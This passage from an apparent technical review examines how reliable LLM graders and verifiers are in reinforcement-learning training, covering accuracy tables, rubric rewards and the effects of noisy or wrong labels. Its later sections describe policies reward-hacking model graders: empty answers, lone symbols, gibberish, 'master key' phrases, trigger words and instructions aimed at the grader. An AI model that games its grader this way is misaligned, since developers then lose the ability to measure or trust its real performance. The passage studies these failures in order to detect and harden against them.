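| GPT-4o mini | 92.9% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.0% | 33.9% |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained) | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| CompassVerifier-3B (trained) | 90.0% | 84.6% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I (trained) | 82.5% | 78.1% |
| Math-Verify (rules) | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Rejecting every answer | 50.0% | 70.9% |

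The strongest general models beat the trained verifiers on the standard set. Math-Verify did poorly mainly because half the questions have multiple-choice or free-text answers, which it isn't designed for. It scored 85.6% on numerical answers, compared with 98.0% for gpt-oss-120b.

In the hard set, 709 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, so a grader that rejects everything scores 70.9%, and GPT-4o mini barely beats that. The set is also not a fair test of the five models used to select it, because it contains only answers that two or three of them misjudged.

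Some grading mistakes come from the form of the answer. GPT-4o graded 97% of integer answers correctly, but only 87% of answers with several values and 78% of equations. Yan and colleagues found that graders often reject a correct set of values because it is in a different order from the reference. Adding a sentence to the grader's instructions saying that order doesn't matter might prevent this.

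Removing the reference answer lowered accuracy far more than switching between good models did. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, so it made five times as many errors. The best of the twelve models tested both ways reached only 80.2% without the reference. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar drop on questions about solar-cell materials.

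Even with the reference, Qwen3-14B rejected 16.6% of the correct answers in that study and accepted 10.3% of the wrong ones. Only 20.4% of the answers were correct, so about a third of the ones it accepted were wrong.

Newer graders do better on some tasks. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, every judge agreed with human labels on more than 96% of 150 answers. The best, Qwen3.6-Plus, reached 97.3%, the same rate at which the human annotators agreed with each other, so the test could hardly detect a better judge.

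But a verifier's accuracy on one set of answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. The small verifier xVerify-0.5B-I scores 82.5% on Yan and colleagues' standard set and about 89% on Li and colleagues' benchmark. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, it scores 98.5% on 1,000 answers from a single policy, half of them correct. These figures don't show how accurate it would be on a new task, or on answers from a policy trained against it.

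### From a rubric to a reward

A rubric splits the judgement into smaller questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as a weighted share of the criteria:

reward = (weight of criteria met + weight of faults avoided) / total weight

They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and faults 0.9. Here is how three explanations would score on a four-criterion rubric for the encryption question:

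| Criterion | Weight | Honest explanation | Same, plus invented breach | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says encryption in transit is unconfirmed (essential) | 1.0 | yes | yes | no |
| Says the document covers only stored data (important) | 0.7 | yes | yes | no |
| Suggests whom to ask (optional) | 0.3 | no | no | no |
| Avoids unsupported claims (fault avoided) | 0.9 | yes | no | yes |
| Reward | 2.9 | 2.6/2.9 = 0.90 | 1.7/2.9 = 0.59 | 0.9/2.9 = 0.31 |

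The blank explanation gets 0.31 because it contains nothing false. An explanation that meets only the important criterion and invents a detail gets 0.7/2.9, or 0.24, so training would favour the blank one. Subtracting the weight of each fault committed, instead of adding the weight of each fault avoided, lowers every rollout's reward by the same 0.31, so GRPO's advantages don't change and training would still favour the blank explanation.

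A criterion about a fault has to describe the good behaviour, as "avoids unsupported claims" does, because the formula adds the weight when the grader returns yes. One example that Gunjal and colleagues give from their medical dataset describes the fault itself: "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". If a grader takes that literally, it returns yes when the answer leaves out the risks, and the formula rewards the omission.

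Checking each criterion in a separate call takes a lot of compute. The rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* average 7.5 criteria, so 16 rollouts for one prompt would need 120 calls. Each call also has to include the whole answer. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the research reports being graded average 7,100 tokens. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) describes an option that takes less compute, an eight-billion-parameter verifier that learned from a larger model to check all the criteria in one pass.

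Single criteria are still not easy to judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, one weak rubric judge, measured against a panel of frontier models, made 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives on medical criteria. On scientific criteria the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on met criteria and the accuracy on unmet ones, so guessing gives 50%.)

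A more expensive judge isn't necessarily better. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on whether a cited source supports a claim, and the cheaper ones were competitive. However, the judges differed substantially in how readily they passed a citation.

### Does training on rubrics work better?

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. In each GRPO run, a model grader gave every rollout a single rating from 1 to 10. The runs differed in what the grader had to go on:

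| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating with no reference or rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rating with a rubric written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rating with a rubric written from the reference | 35.9% |
| Rating with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

In the study by Gunjal and colleagues, the best rubric raised the score by 12 points over a plain rating. Giving the grader a reference answer without a rubric raised it by nearly eight. The researchers write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" rating with a reference, but the difference is 0.3 points.

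Policies trained with model-written rubrics scored clearly lower when the model writing the rubrics had no reference answer (32.0% against 35.9%). A more capable rubric writer may close part of the gap. In another comparison without references, policies trained with GPT-4o's rubrics scored 34.2%, while those trained with rubrics from five other models scored between 31.1% and 32.7%. For a team that already has good reference answers, turning them into rubrics is a cheap improvement. A team without them should probably spend first on experts to write answers or correct the rubrics.

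In every rubric run in the table, the grader read the whole rubric and chose its own rating instead of using the formula. In the main experiments, this worked better overall than adding up fixed weights. One generic list of criteria for every prompt did worse because it missed what each question required.

The details of the weights didn't seem to matter much either. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the faults left it at 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The full rubric scored 35.9% in the first comparison and 37.2% in this one, apparently with the same setup, so a difference of a point or two may be chance.

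The gains may also be inflated. In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini graded both the training and the HealthBench test, so the policy may have learned to suit that model's biases. GPQA-Diamond provides better evidence because it is a multiple-choice science exam, so GPT-4o mini's biases could not have affected the grading. The model trained with rubrics beat the one trained on plain ratings there by 7% in relative terms.

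Rubrics helped weak graders most. With Qwen-7B-Instruct as the grader, adding the rubric raised the trained policy's score by 4.7 points, which nearly closed the gap with larger graders.

A rubric can also be wrong, and a grader that applies it perfectly will then reward answers that repeat the mistake. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) asked for the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, based on documents that reported no prevention trials. A model-written rubric treated the lack of trials as a probability of zero. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the documents give no figure scored 36.

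One response is to train the model that writes the rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), rubrics from a model trained on people's preferences between reports led to better research agents than rubrics from GPT-5 or a general rubric written by people.

### What the laboratories use

Yan and colleagues report that in early 2025, DeepSeek used rules to reward R1 in order to prevent reward hacking, while ByteDance's Seed team used model graders for Seed1.5-Thinking in order to get a more precise and robust signal.

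DeepSeek has since given model graders a larger role. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training the model to judge answers while it learns to write them, so that it can use its own reasoning when it grades. According to DeepSeek, this gives "highly robust scoring" and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. This may not be a reversal of R1's approach, because R1's rules were for reasoning tasks with checkable answers. But if the policy and the grader are the same model, an error in what it has learned may both produce a wrong answer and lead the grader to accept it.

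Other work suggests that large-scale training now mixes several kinds of grader. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that rubrics, model graders and code all have a practical role. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) says that training on rubrics is "increasingly becoming the default recipe" for open-ended tasks.

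*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* proposes training without a grader. It argues that a rubric reward inherits the grader's biases and combines many verdicts into one number, which doesn't show which criterion the policy failed. Instead, a teacher model is given the rubric before it answers, and the policy learns from the teacher without seeing the rubric.

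## What grader errors do to training

A grader's error rate alone is a poor guide to how much its errors harm training. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and the model still came within four points of one trained on correct rewards. In another, the grader's only fault was that it accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The second grader did more harm because the policy could learn to trigger its error by writing "python", which isn't possible when errors occur at random.

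### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose the grader's errors depend only on whether a rollout is good or bad. Let the true reward be 1 for a good rollout and 0 for a bad one. With FPR and FNR standing for the false-positive and false-negative rates, Gupta and Joshi give one formula for both kinds of rollout:

expected reward = FPR + J × true reward, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

If a grader accepts 10% of bad rollouts and rejects 20% of good ones, J is 0.7. A bad rollout gets 0.1 on average and a good one gets 0.8. In a group with three good rollouts out of eight, the average is 0.1 + 0.7 × 3/8, or 0.3625. A good rollout is then 0.4375 above the average, and a bad one is 0.2625 below it. With a perfect grader, the differences would be 0.625 and 0.375, so the errors shrink both to exactly 70% of their original size. The constant 0.1 drops out because it raises the group's average by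 as much as it raises each rollout's reward.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, σ, so the average gap in advantage between good and bad rollouts is J/σ. Here that is 0.7/0.48, or 1.46, compared with 2.07 for a perfect grader. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this gap to work out how the share of bad rollouts for a prompt, b, changes during training:

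rate of change of b = −η × (J/σ) × b² × (1 − b)²

The learning rate η and the other factors are positive, so the sign of J sets the direction of training. If J is above zero, bad rollouts become rarer. If J is zero, as with a coin toss or a grader that accepts everything, training favours neither good nor bad rollouts. If J is below zero, the grader favours bad rollouts and they come to dominate. Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J is positive, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

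This conclusion assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting from the original model. With such a penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J puts that point closer to the original model, so training longer won't make up for the lower J.

### One wrong verdict in a group of eight

J describes an average over many groups. In a single group, a grader error can give a rollout an advantage with the wrong sign. In the encryption example, three of the eight rollouts had the correct label. The table shows how one error changes the advantages.

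| Grader | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no error | +1.29 | – | – | −0.77 |
| Rejects one correct answer | +1.73 | −0.58 | – | −0.58 |
| Accepts one wrong answer | +1.00 | – | +1.00 | −1.00 |

A correct answer that the grader rejects gets an advantage of −0.58, so training pushes it down as hard as a wrong one. Training pushes the two remaining correct answers up more strongly than it would have without the error, which partly compensates.

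On a hard prompt, if the grader rejects the only correct rollout of eight, all the rewards are 0 and the prompt has no effect on training. But if all eight are wrong and the grader accepts one, that wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and training makes it more likely. If such errors are random, their effects cancel out over many prompts, but they still make training noisier.

### How much random error can a policy tolerate?

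Rad and colleagues tested the role of J by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 programming problems. They graded each rollout with unit tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table shows averages over five runs of 1,410 training steps.

| FPR | FNR | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
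| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes at zero, as the formula predicts, but the noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training stopped. On a fixed budget, then, slower learning means a worse model. The collapse at −0.1 is also more complete than the formula suggests. Rad and colleagues think overlong answers may have contributed, because the training software gives them a reward of 0 even when they are on the way to a correct solution.

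At a J of 0.3, false positives harm training more than false negatives, and the early stages of training explain this better than the late stages. When about one rollout in eight is good, a grader with only false negatives gives few rewards, so σ is small and J/σ is about 1.6. With only false positives, most rollouts earn a reward and J/σ is about 0.7. In groups of eight, many of which contain no reward, the difference shrinks to roughly 0.75 against 0.60. Rad and colleagues link the greater harm from false positives to their formula for the late stages, but that formula predicts the opposite, with faster progress when there are no false negatives. In the arithmetic experiments below, random false negatives harmed one of the two models more than false positives did.

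Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the result with 40% of rewards reversed in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained models on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and reversed the rewards of every rollout for a randomly chosen share of questions. With 40% reversed, J is only 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed. Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant of errors, and its accuracy fell to 0 with 30% reversed, where J is 0.4. J alone is therefore not enough to predict how much error a given model will tolerate.

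The effect of grader errors also depends on whether they hit whole groups or single rollouts. Reversing every reward in a group changes the sign of every advantage, so if 10% of groups are reversed, 90% of updates are still exactly right. Reversing single rewards disrupts the ranking within many more groups. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compared the two kinds of error on short Python exercises with three unit tests each. The scores are the average share of tests passed on 90 validation problems, at each model's best checkpoint.

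| What they reversed, 10% of the time | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 | 90.5 |
| All results for the whole group | 89.1 | 90.0 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| All results for a single rollout | 86.4 | 86.6 |
| A single result for a single rollout | 85.4 | 87.5 |

Errors in single rollouts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while errors shared by the whole group lowered them by at most 1.4. Lv and colleagues had assumed that shared errors do more harm, so they flipped the grades for whole questions. Most of the results with grader errors come from only one or two runs, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain. In a larger set of runs, Qwen3 8B stayed within a point of its score with clean grades when up to 20% of groups had their grades reversed, though the confidence interval at 20% included a loss of nearly three points.

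Their experiments can't show whether false positives or false negatives are worse. When they varied the two rates separately, each error still applied to the whole group. Every rollout got full marks after a false positive or none after a false negative, and in both cases the identical scores reduced the group's advantages to zero.

### When the reference answer is wrong

A wrong reference answer causes the same grading error every time the question comes up. The policy doesn't affect which questions have wrong references, but the damage depends on whether it ever gives the same wrong answer as the reference.

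*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes corrupting the answers to a set of about 1,200 mathematics problems by changing their signs or adding small numbers. Training still worked well with 60% of the answers corrupted, but with 90% corrupted it did worse than training on a single problem with the right answer. The corruption mostly wasted data, probably because most corrupted answers matched none of the rollouts, so every reward in the group was 0 and the policy learned nothing from the problem.

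*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label active if the policy produces answers that match it, because training then reinforces those answers, and inactive if the policy does not. On a question with an active wrong label, the grader rejects every correct answer and accepts a particular mistake, so J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) is below zero for that question.

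In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied active labels by using a model's own wrong answers as references. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, and they found no safe threshold. According to Gupta and Joshi, the average loss over five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points with 100%.

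Some studies that found little harm may have used fewer wrong labels than reported. The investment firm Bridgewater rechecked a set of supposedly incorrect labels using GPT-5 Pro and human experts, and found that 16% were correct. The harm also depends on the model and the task. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models tolerated up to 70% corrupted labels in mathematics and science, but Llama got worse at 50%, as did Qwen on graph problems. Llama's training reward on mathematics rose almost as fast with corrupted labels as with clean ones, which suggests that Llama was memorising the wrong answers.

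### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted specific faults in an otherwise perfect grader. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they could always calculate the true reward. They trained each model for 500 steps and tested it on 500 new problems.

| Planted fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
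|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

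A grader that rejected a common format did almost no lasting harm, because the policy learned to avoid the format and then improved as usual. Even a grader that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. The policy can't adapt this way if the grader rejects every answer in a subject area, since no answer there earns a reward.

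When the planted word was "Certainly", the policy started with it and then did most of the arithmetic correctly. Once nearly every rollout contained the word, all the rewards in a group were equal and learning stopped. When the planted word was "python", the policy wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output. It couldn't run the code, so its answers were almost always wrong, but training reinforced them anyway.

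Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They take the rollouts that contain a trigger, work out the advantage each would get from a perfect grader, and average the results. A positive value means that rollouts with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. They then trained OLMo on 51 three-word triggers, one at a time. These four are typical:

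| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Share of rollouts at the start | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

The last two triggers have almost the same conditional advantage, but only the more common one, "Reason step by", ruined the model. That phrase comes from the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. The rarer "let me verify" disappeared because the policy found correct answers without it, and training reinforced those instead.

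The starting policy matters as much as the fault. An instruction-trained Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so a grader fault triggered by that word had no effect on it. A lower error rate isn't always safer. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but training with it produced worse models.

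When "python" earned a false reward only half the time, the policy didn't exploit the fault and learned almost normally. This may be partly because correct arithmetic earns more reward on average than "python" once the policy is right more than half the time.

When a perfect grader was used for one step in ten, policies that would otherwise have plateaued also improved after a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

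### Why a judge's accuracy is only a rough guide

Real model graders make both random and systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi report that when Yan and colleagues trained a policy with judges of different accuracy, judges that scored 81% or less on their benchmark made the policy worse than before training, while those that scored 92% or more improved it. Those figures match the scores of Qwen3-1.7B (81.1%) and Qwen3-4B (92.0%).

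A number between the two would not work as a universal pass mark. The benchmark has equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so J is twice the accuracy minus one, and an accuracy of 81.1% gives a J of 0.62. If that judge's errors were random, a policy should still learn from it, only more slowly. Either the judge did much worse on the policy's own answers than on the benchmark, or training could amplify its errors (the next section covers how policies exploit real judges).

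### Noise in graded scores

J doesn't apply directly to graders that give scores between 0 and 1, but their errors can still be large compared with the real differences within a group. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse, as the example with scores of 0.80 and 0.81 showed.

Let s be the standard deviation of true quality within a group, n the standard deviation of the judge's error on one call, and m the number of calls averaged for each answer. If the errors are independent, then:

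share of the score variance due to noise = (n²/m) / (s² + n²/m)

The table uses a judge whose error on each call has a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Spread of true quality (s) | Noise share, 1 call | Noise share, 4 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 86% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Averaging several grader calls per answer helps most when the real differences in quality between answers are about as large as the grader's noise. It's unnecessary when the differences are much larger. If all eight answers in a group are equally good, averaging doesn't help, because four calls per answer halve the noise but dividing by the group's standard deviation scales it back up to full size. For such groups, it's better to skip the update or turn the division off.

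Averaging also helps only if the errors differ from call to call. A judge that wrongly rejects 20% of good answers and accepts 20% of bad ones has a J of 0.6. If its errors are independent, a majority vote of three calls cuts both rates to 10.4% and raises J to 0.79. If the judge overrates long answers every time, a majority vote won't remove that error.

A pass mark can remove grader noise from some groups. With a pass mark of 0.5, eight answers with a true quality of 0.80 all pass, so the policy correctly learns nothing from comparing them. But if their true quality is 0.50, about half pass by luck, and the advantages are around +1 and −1. A pass mark also discards the difference between 0.55 and 0.95, and between a near miss and nonsense. When no rollout passes, only the smooth score provides a signal, so smooth scores suit tasks on which the policy still mostly fails, provided the judge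 can reliably tell better failures from worse ones.

Lv and colleagues also tested noisy graded scores by using three reward models to train policies on open-ended requests for help. The reward models picked the better of two answers 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. When GPT-4o compared the policies' answers to 200 requests, the policy trained with the 85% model had a net win rate of only 4% over the one trained with the 75% model, but about 25% over the one trained with the 65% model. The 65% model's scores also clustered around 0.5, with about a third of the variance of the 85% model's scores, so Lv and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of clustering and lower accuracy.

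### How reward can rise while correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses how wrong answers spread when a grader accepts them. It assumes a fixed grader that never rejects a correct answer, and it treats training as a smooth flow in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. If p is the share of answers that the grader accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the share of correct answers is p × (1 − q).

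Suppose the grader accepts 60% of answers and 30% of those are wrong, so 42% of all answers are correct. If acceptance rises to 66% and the wrong share rises to 40%, only 39.6% are correct. The reward has gone up by six points while correctness has gone down by 2.4. In general, correctness falls whenever

p × (growth of q) > (1 − q) × (growth of p)

The left side is what the policy loses as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is what it gains from higher acceptance.

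Moya and colleagues trace the growth of q to two causes. First, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. Second, a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more. For example, a grader that checks only labels rewards a policy for learning to write "needs review", and if the policy tends to invent explanations when it uses that label, those become more common too. The second effect can also disfavour accepted errors, in which case q may fall.

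In a simple simulation, reward and correctness both rose when the starting share of accepted errors was 10%. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

They also prove that no one can detect accepted errors from the training record alone. The record contains prompts, answers and rewards, which would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Logging more of it doesn't help, nor does any method that uses only the policy and the grader. Someone has to check some of the accepted answers independently.

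In their language-model experiment, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace the digits in a sequence, but the grader checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were wrong answers that the grader would accept, so the model did not have to discover such answers on its own. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

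Moya and colleagues then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and added a correction that makes the errors they found less likely without slowing the rise in acceptance. Correctness reached 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer. The audits in this experiment were always right, but human reviewers of open-ended answers will sometimes be wrong.

### Gains from random rewards

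Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training on random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, even though a random reward has a J of zero and so shouldn't teach a policy anything. Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

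Researchers disagree about what causes the gains. One explanation is that clipping, a limit on how far each update can change the policy, favours what the model already does often, which for this Qwen model includes a useful habit of reasoning in code. Another is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers argue that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, which also appear in some strong models from other families.

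Lv and colleagues found something similar when they rewarded phrases such as "we know that" regardless of the answer. Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500, within six points of its score when trained on correct rewards. Its score later fell as the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before answering.

Improvement over the untrained model is therefore weak evidence that a grader works. A fairer test also includes training runs with random rewards, as Chang and colleagues' BLEU experiments did, and with rewards for format alone, then compares all the results on a benchmark newer than the model. In Bridgewater's experiment, training on entirely wrong labels left Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy 9% lower than training on clean data, and also lower than training on format alone. The comparison with the format run showed that the wrong labels had done harm, which a comparison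 with the untrained model could have hidden.

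## How a policy learns to exploit a model grader

Egashira and colleagues had to add faults to their arithmetic grader, but model graders already have them. Some accept a single punctuation mark as a correct answer. A policy can discover such a fault during training and end up writing almost nothing but answers that exploit it, as happened in five of ten runs against one model grader. More accurate graders are usually, but not always, harder to fool. Even a grader that applies its rubric without error can reward worse answers if the rubric omits something important.

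### From a rare accident to a habit

The policy samples its answers partly at random, so it occasionally produces something odd, such as an empty answer. Training draws so many samples that even very unlikely answers turn up. In the runs by Huang and colleagues described below, each step sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 prompts. Over 450 steps, the policy produced nearly 3.7 million answers, so an answer with a one-in-a-million chance should appear three or four times.

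If the grader accepts an empty answer on a hard prompt where the other seven rollouts in the group fail, that answer gets as large a boost as a lone correct answer would. It gets no boost on an easy prompt where the other seven are correct, so empty answers spread first on the prompts that the policy can't solve.

Exploits such as empty answers don't have to work every time. If the grader accepts 30% of empty answers, they earn more reward on average than honest attempts on any prompt that the policy solves less than 30% of the time. The policy can also reuse them without adapting them to each prompt, so what it learns on one hard prompt carries over to the others.

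Once nearly every rollout is empty, further training can do little to reverse the pattern. Even if the grader accepts some empty answers and rejects others, the updates cancel out because they raise and lower the probability of the same answer. Correct answers could still be reinforced, but the policy rarely produces them.

### What fools a judge, and how often

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the term "master keys" for answers that consist only of a single symbol or a stock phrase for introducing reasoning, with no solution. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 6.0%. Larger judges were not reliably less vulnerable. When a policy was trained against a judge vulnerable to the stock phrases, 94% of its outputs became one of those phrases.

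The ten runs come from another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, in which a judge gave yes-or-no verdicts on mathematics problems. Five of the runs, which differed in their random seeds, collapsed, mostly onto empty answers, and the habit became established within about 170 steps. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe. Even if a grader ruins half of all runs, three runs in a row will succeed one time in eight.

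Style can also mislead a grader. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a policy trained on a process reward model, a grader that scores each step of the reasoning. When the researchers rephrased the policy's answers, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

### A more accurate verifier that trained a worse policy

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a rule-based checker, and then with the same checker backed by a small language model that judged only the answers the rules had rejected. They first used an off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, then fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On answers the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

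They also tried general-verifier, another fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model, and repeated some runs on a second mathematics dataset and on general science. The table gives scores for the best checkpoint of each run. The mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks, and the science score is for GPQA-Diamond.

| Grader | Mathematics, DeepscaleR | Mathematics, Skywork-OR1 | General science |
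|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules + off-the-shelf model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules + general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules + their fine-tuned model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The off-the-shelf model improved on the rules-only result by 2.3 points. The fine-tuned version was more accurate but improved on it by only 0.6, and on the other two datasets it did worse than the rules. In science, the policy ended up slightly below its untrained score.

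GPT-4o regraded answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. On DeepscaleR, the fine-tuned verifier's reward and GPT-4o's stayed close until about step 450. Then the verifier's reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's reward and the benchmark scores fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single character or with long stretches of meaningless text. The two rewards diverged in the same way at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and about step 200 in science.

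The fine-tuning examples were judgements of answers from a competent 32-billion-parameter model, so they probably included few empty or nonsensical answers, or anything similar. But fine-tuning doesn't always cause the problem, since general-verifier is also fine-tuned and gave good results on all three datasets. The comparison with the off-the-shelf model is also slightly confounded, because the two models got different prompts and only the fine-tuned model's prompt included the question.

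### Why an attack test doesn't settle the matter

Huang and colleagues then attacked a range of verifiers directly by giving them 13 kinds of bad answer to 471 problems. The table shows how often five of the verifiers accepted six of these kinds of answer.

| Kind of bad answer | Off-the-shelf 1.5B | Their fine-tuned 1.5B | general-verifier | xVerify-3B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be correct | 21.7% | 35.0% | 22.1% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
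| Explanatory text | 25.5% | 27.6% | 28.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Empty or a lone symbol | 23.6% | 29.5% | 5.9% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Gibberish | 20.8% | 10.6% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Formatting code | 13.6% | 15.5% | 7.2% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Instructions to the grader | 5.3% | 16.1% | 3.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The off-the-shelf model accepted nearly as many empty answers as the fine-tuned model and twice as much gibberish, yet no policy exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same starting policy exploited the fine-tuned model with empty answers and gibberish. Luck may have played a part, as it evidently did in the ten runs that differed by seed.

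The rate at which a judge accepts bad answers also varies between tests. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of the master keys but almost none of the bad answers here. The two tests used different bad answers and probably different judge instructions, so a low rate on one test is weak evidence of how the judge will handle answers or instructions that the test didn't include.

xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, had the most encouraging result. Huang and colleagues argue that a bad answer can steer a verifier's written reasoning, so a verifier that writes none is harder to mislead this way. When they trained a policy using rules followed by xVerify-3B, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. The policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.4% for the one trained with the off-the-shelf model. This was one run, and AIME has only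 30 problems, but the result supports using a direct verdict when the grader only has to compare a short answer with a reference.

### Hardening a judge against known tricks

Developers can also train a judge to reject the tricks they know about. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* introduces judges called Master-RMs that resist its master keys. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, scored 95.2% and 86.8% on Yan and colleagues' two test sets, about the same as the best general models scored when Yan and colleagues tested them. This training therefore doesn't seem to have made the judge less accurate on ordinary answers.

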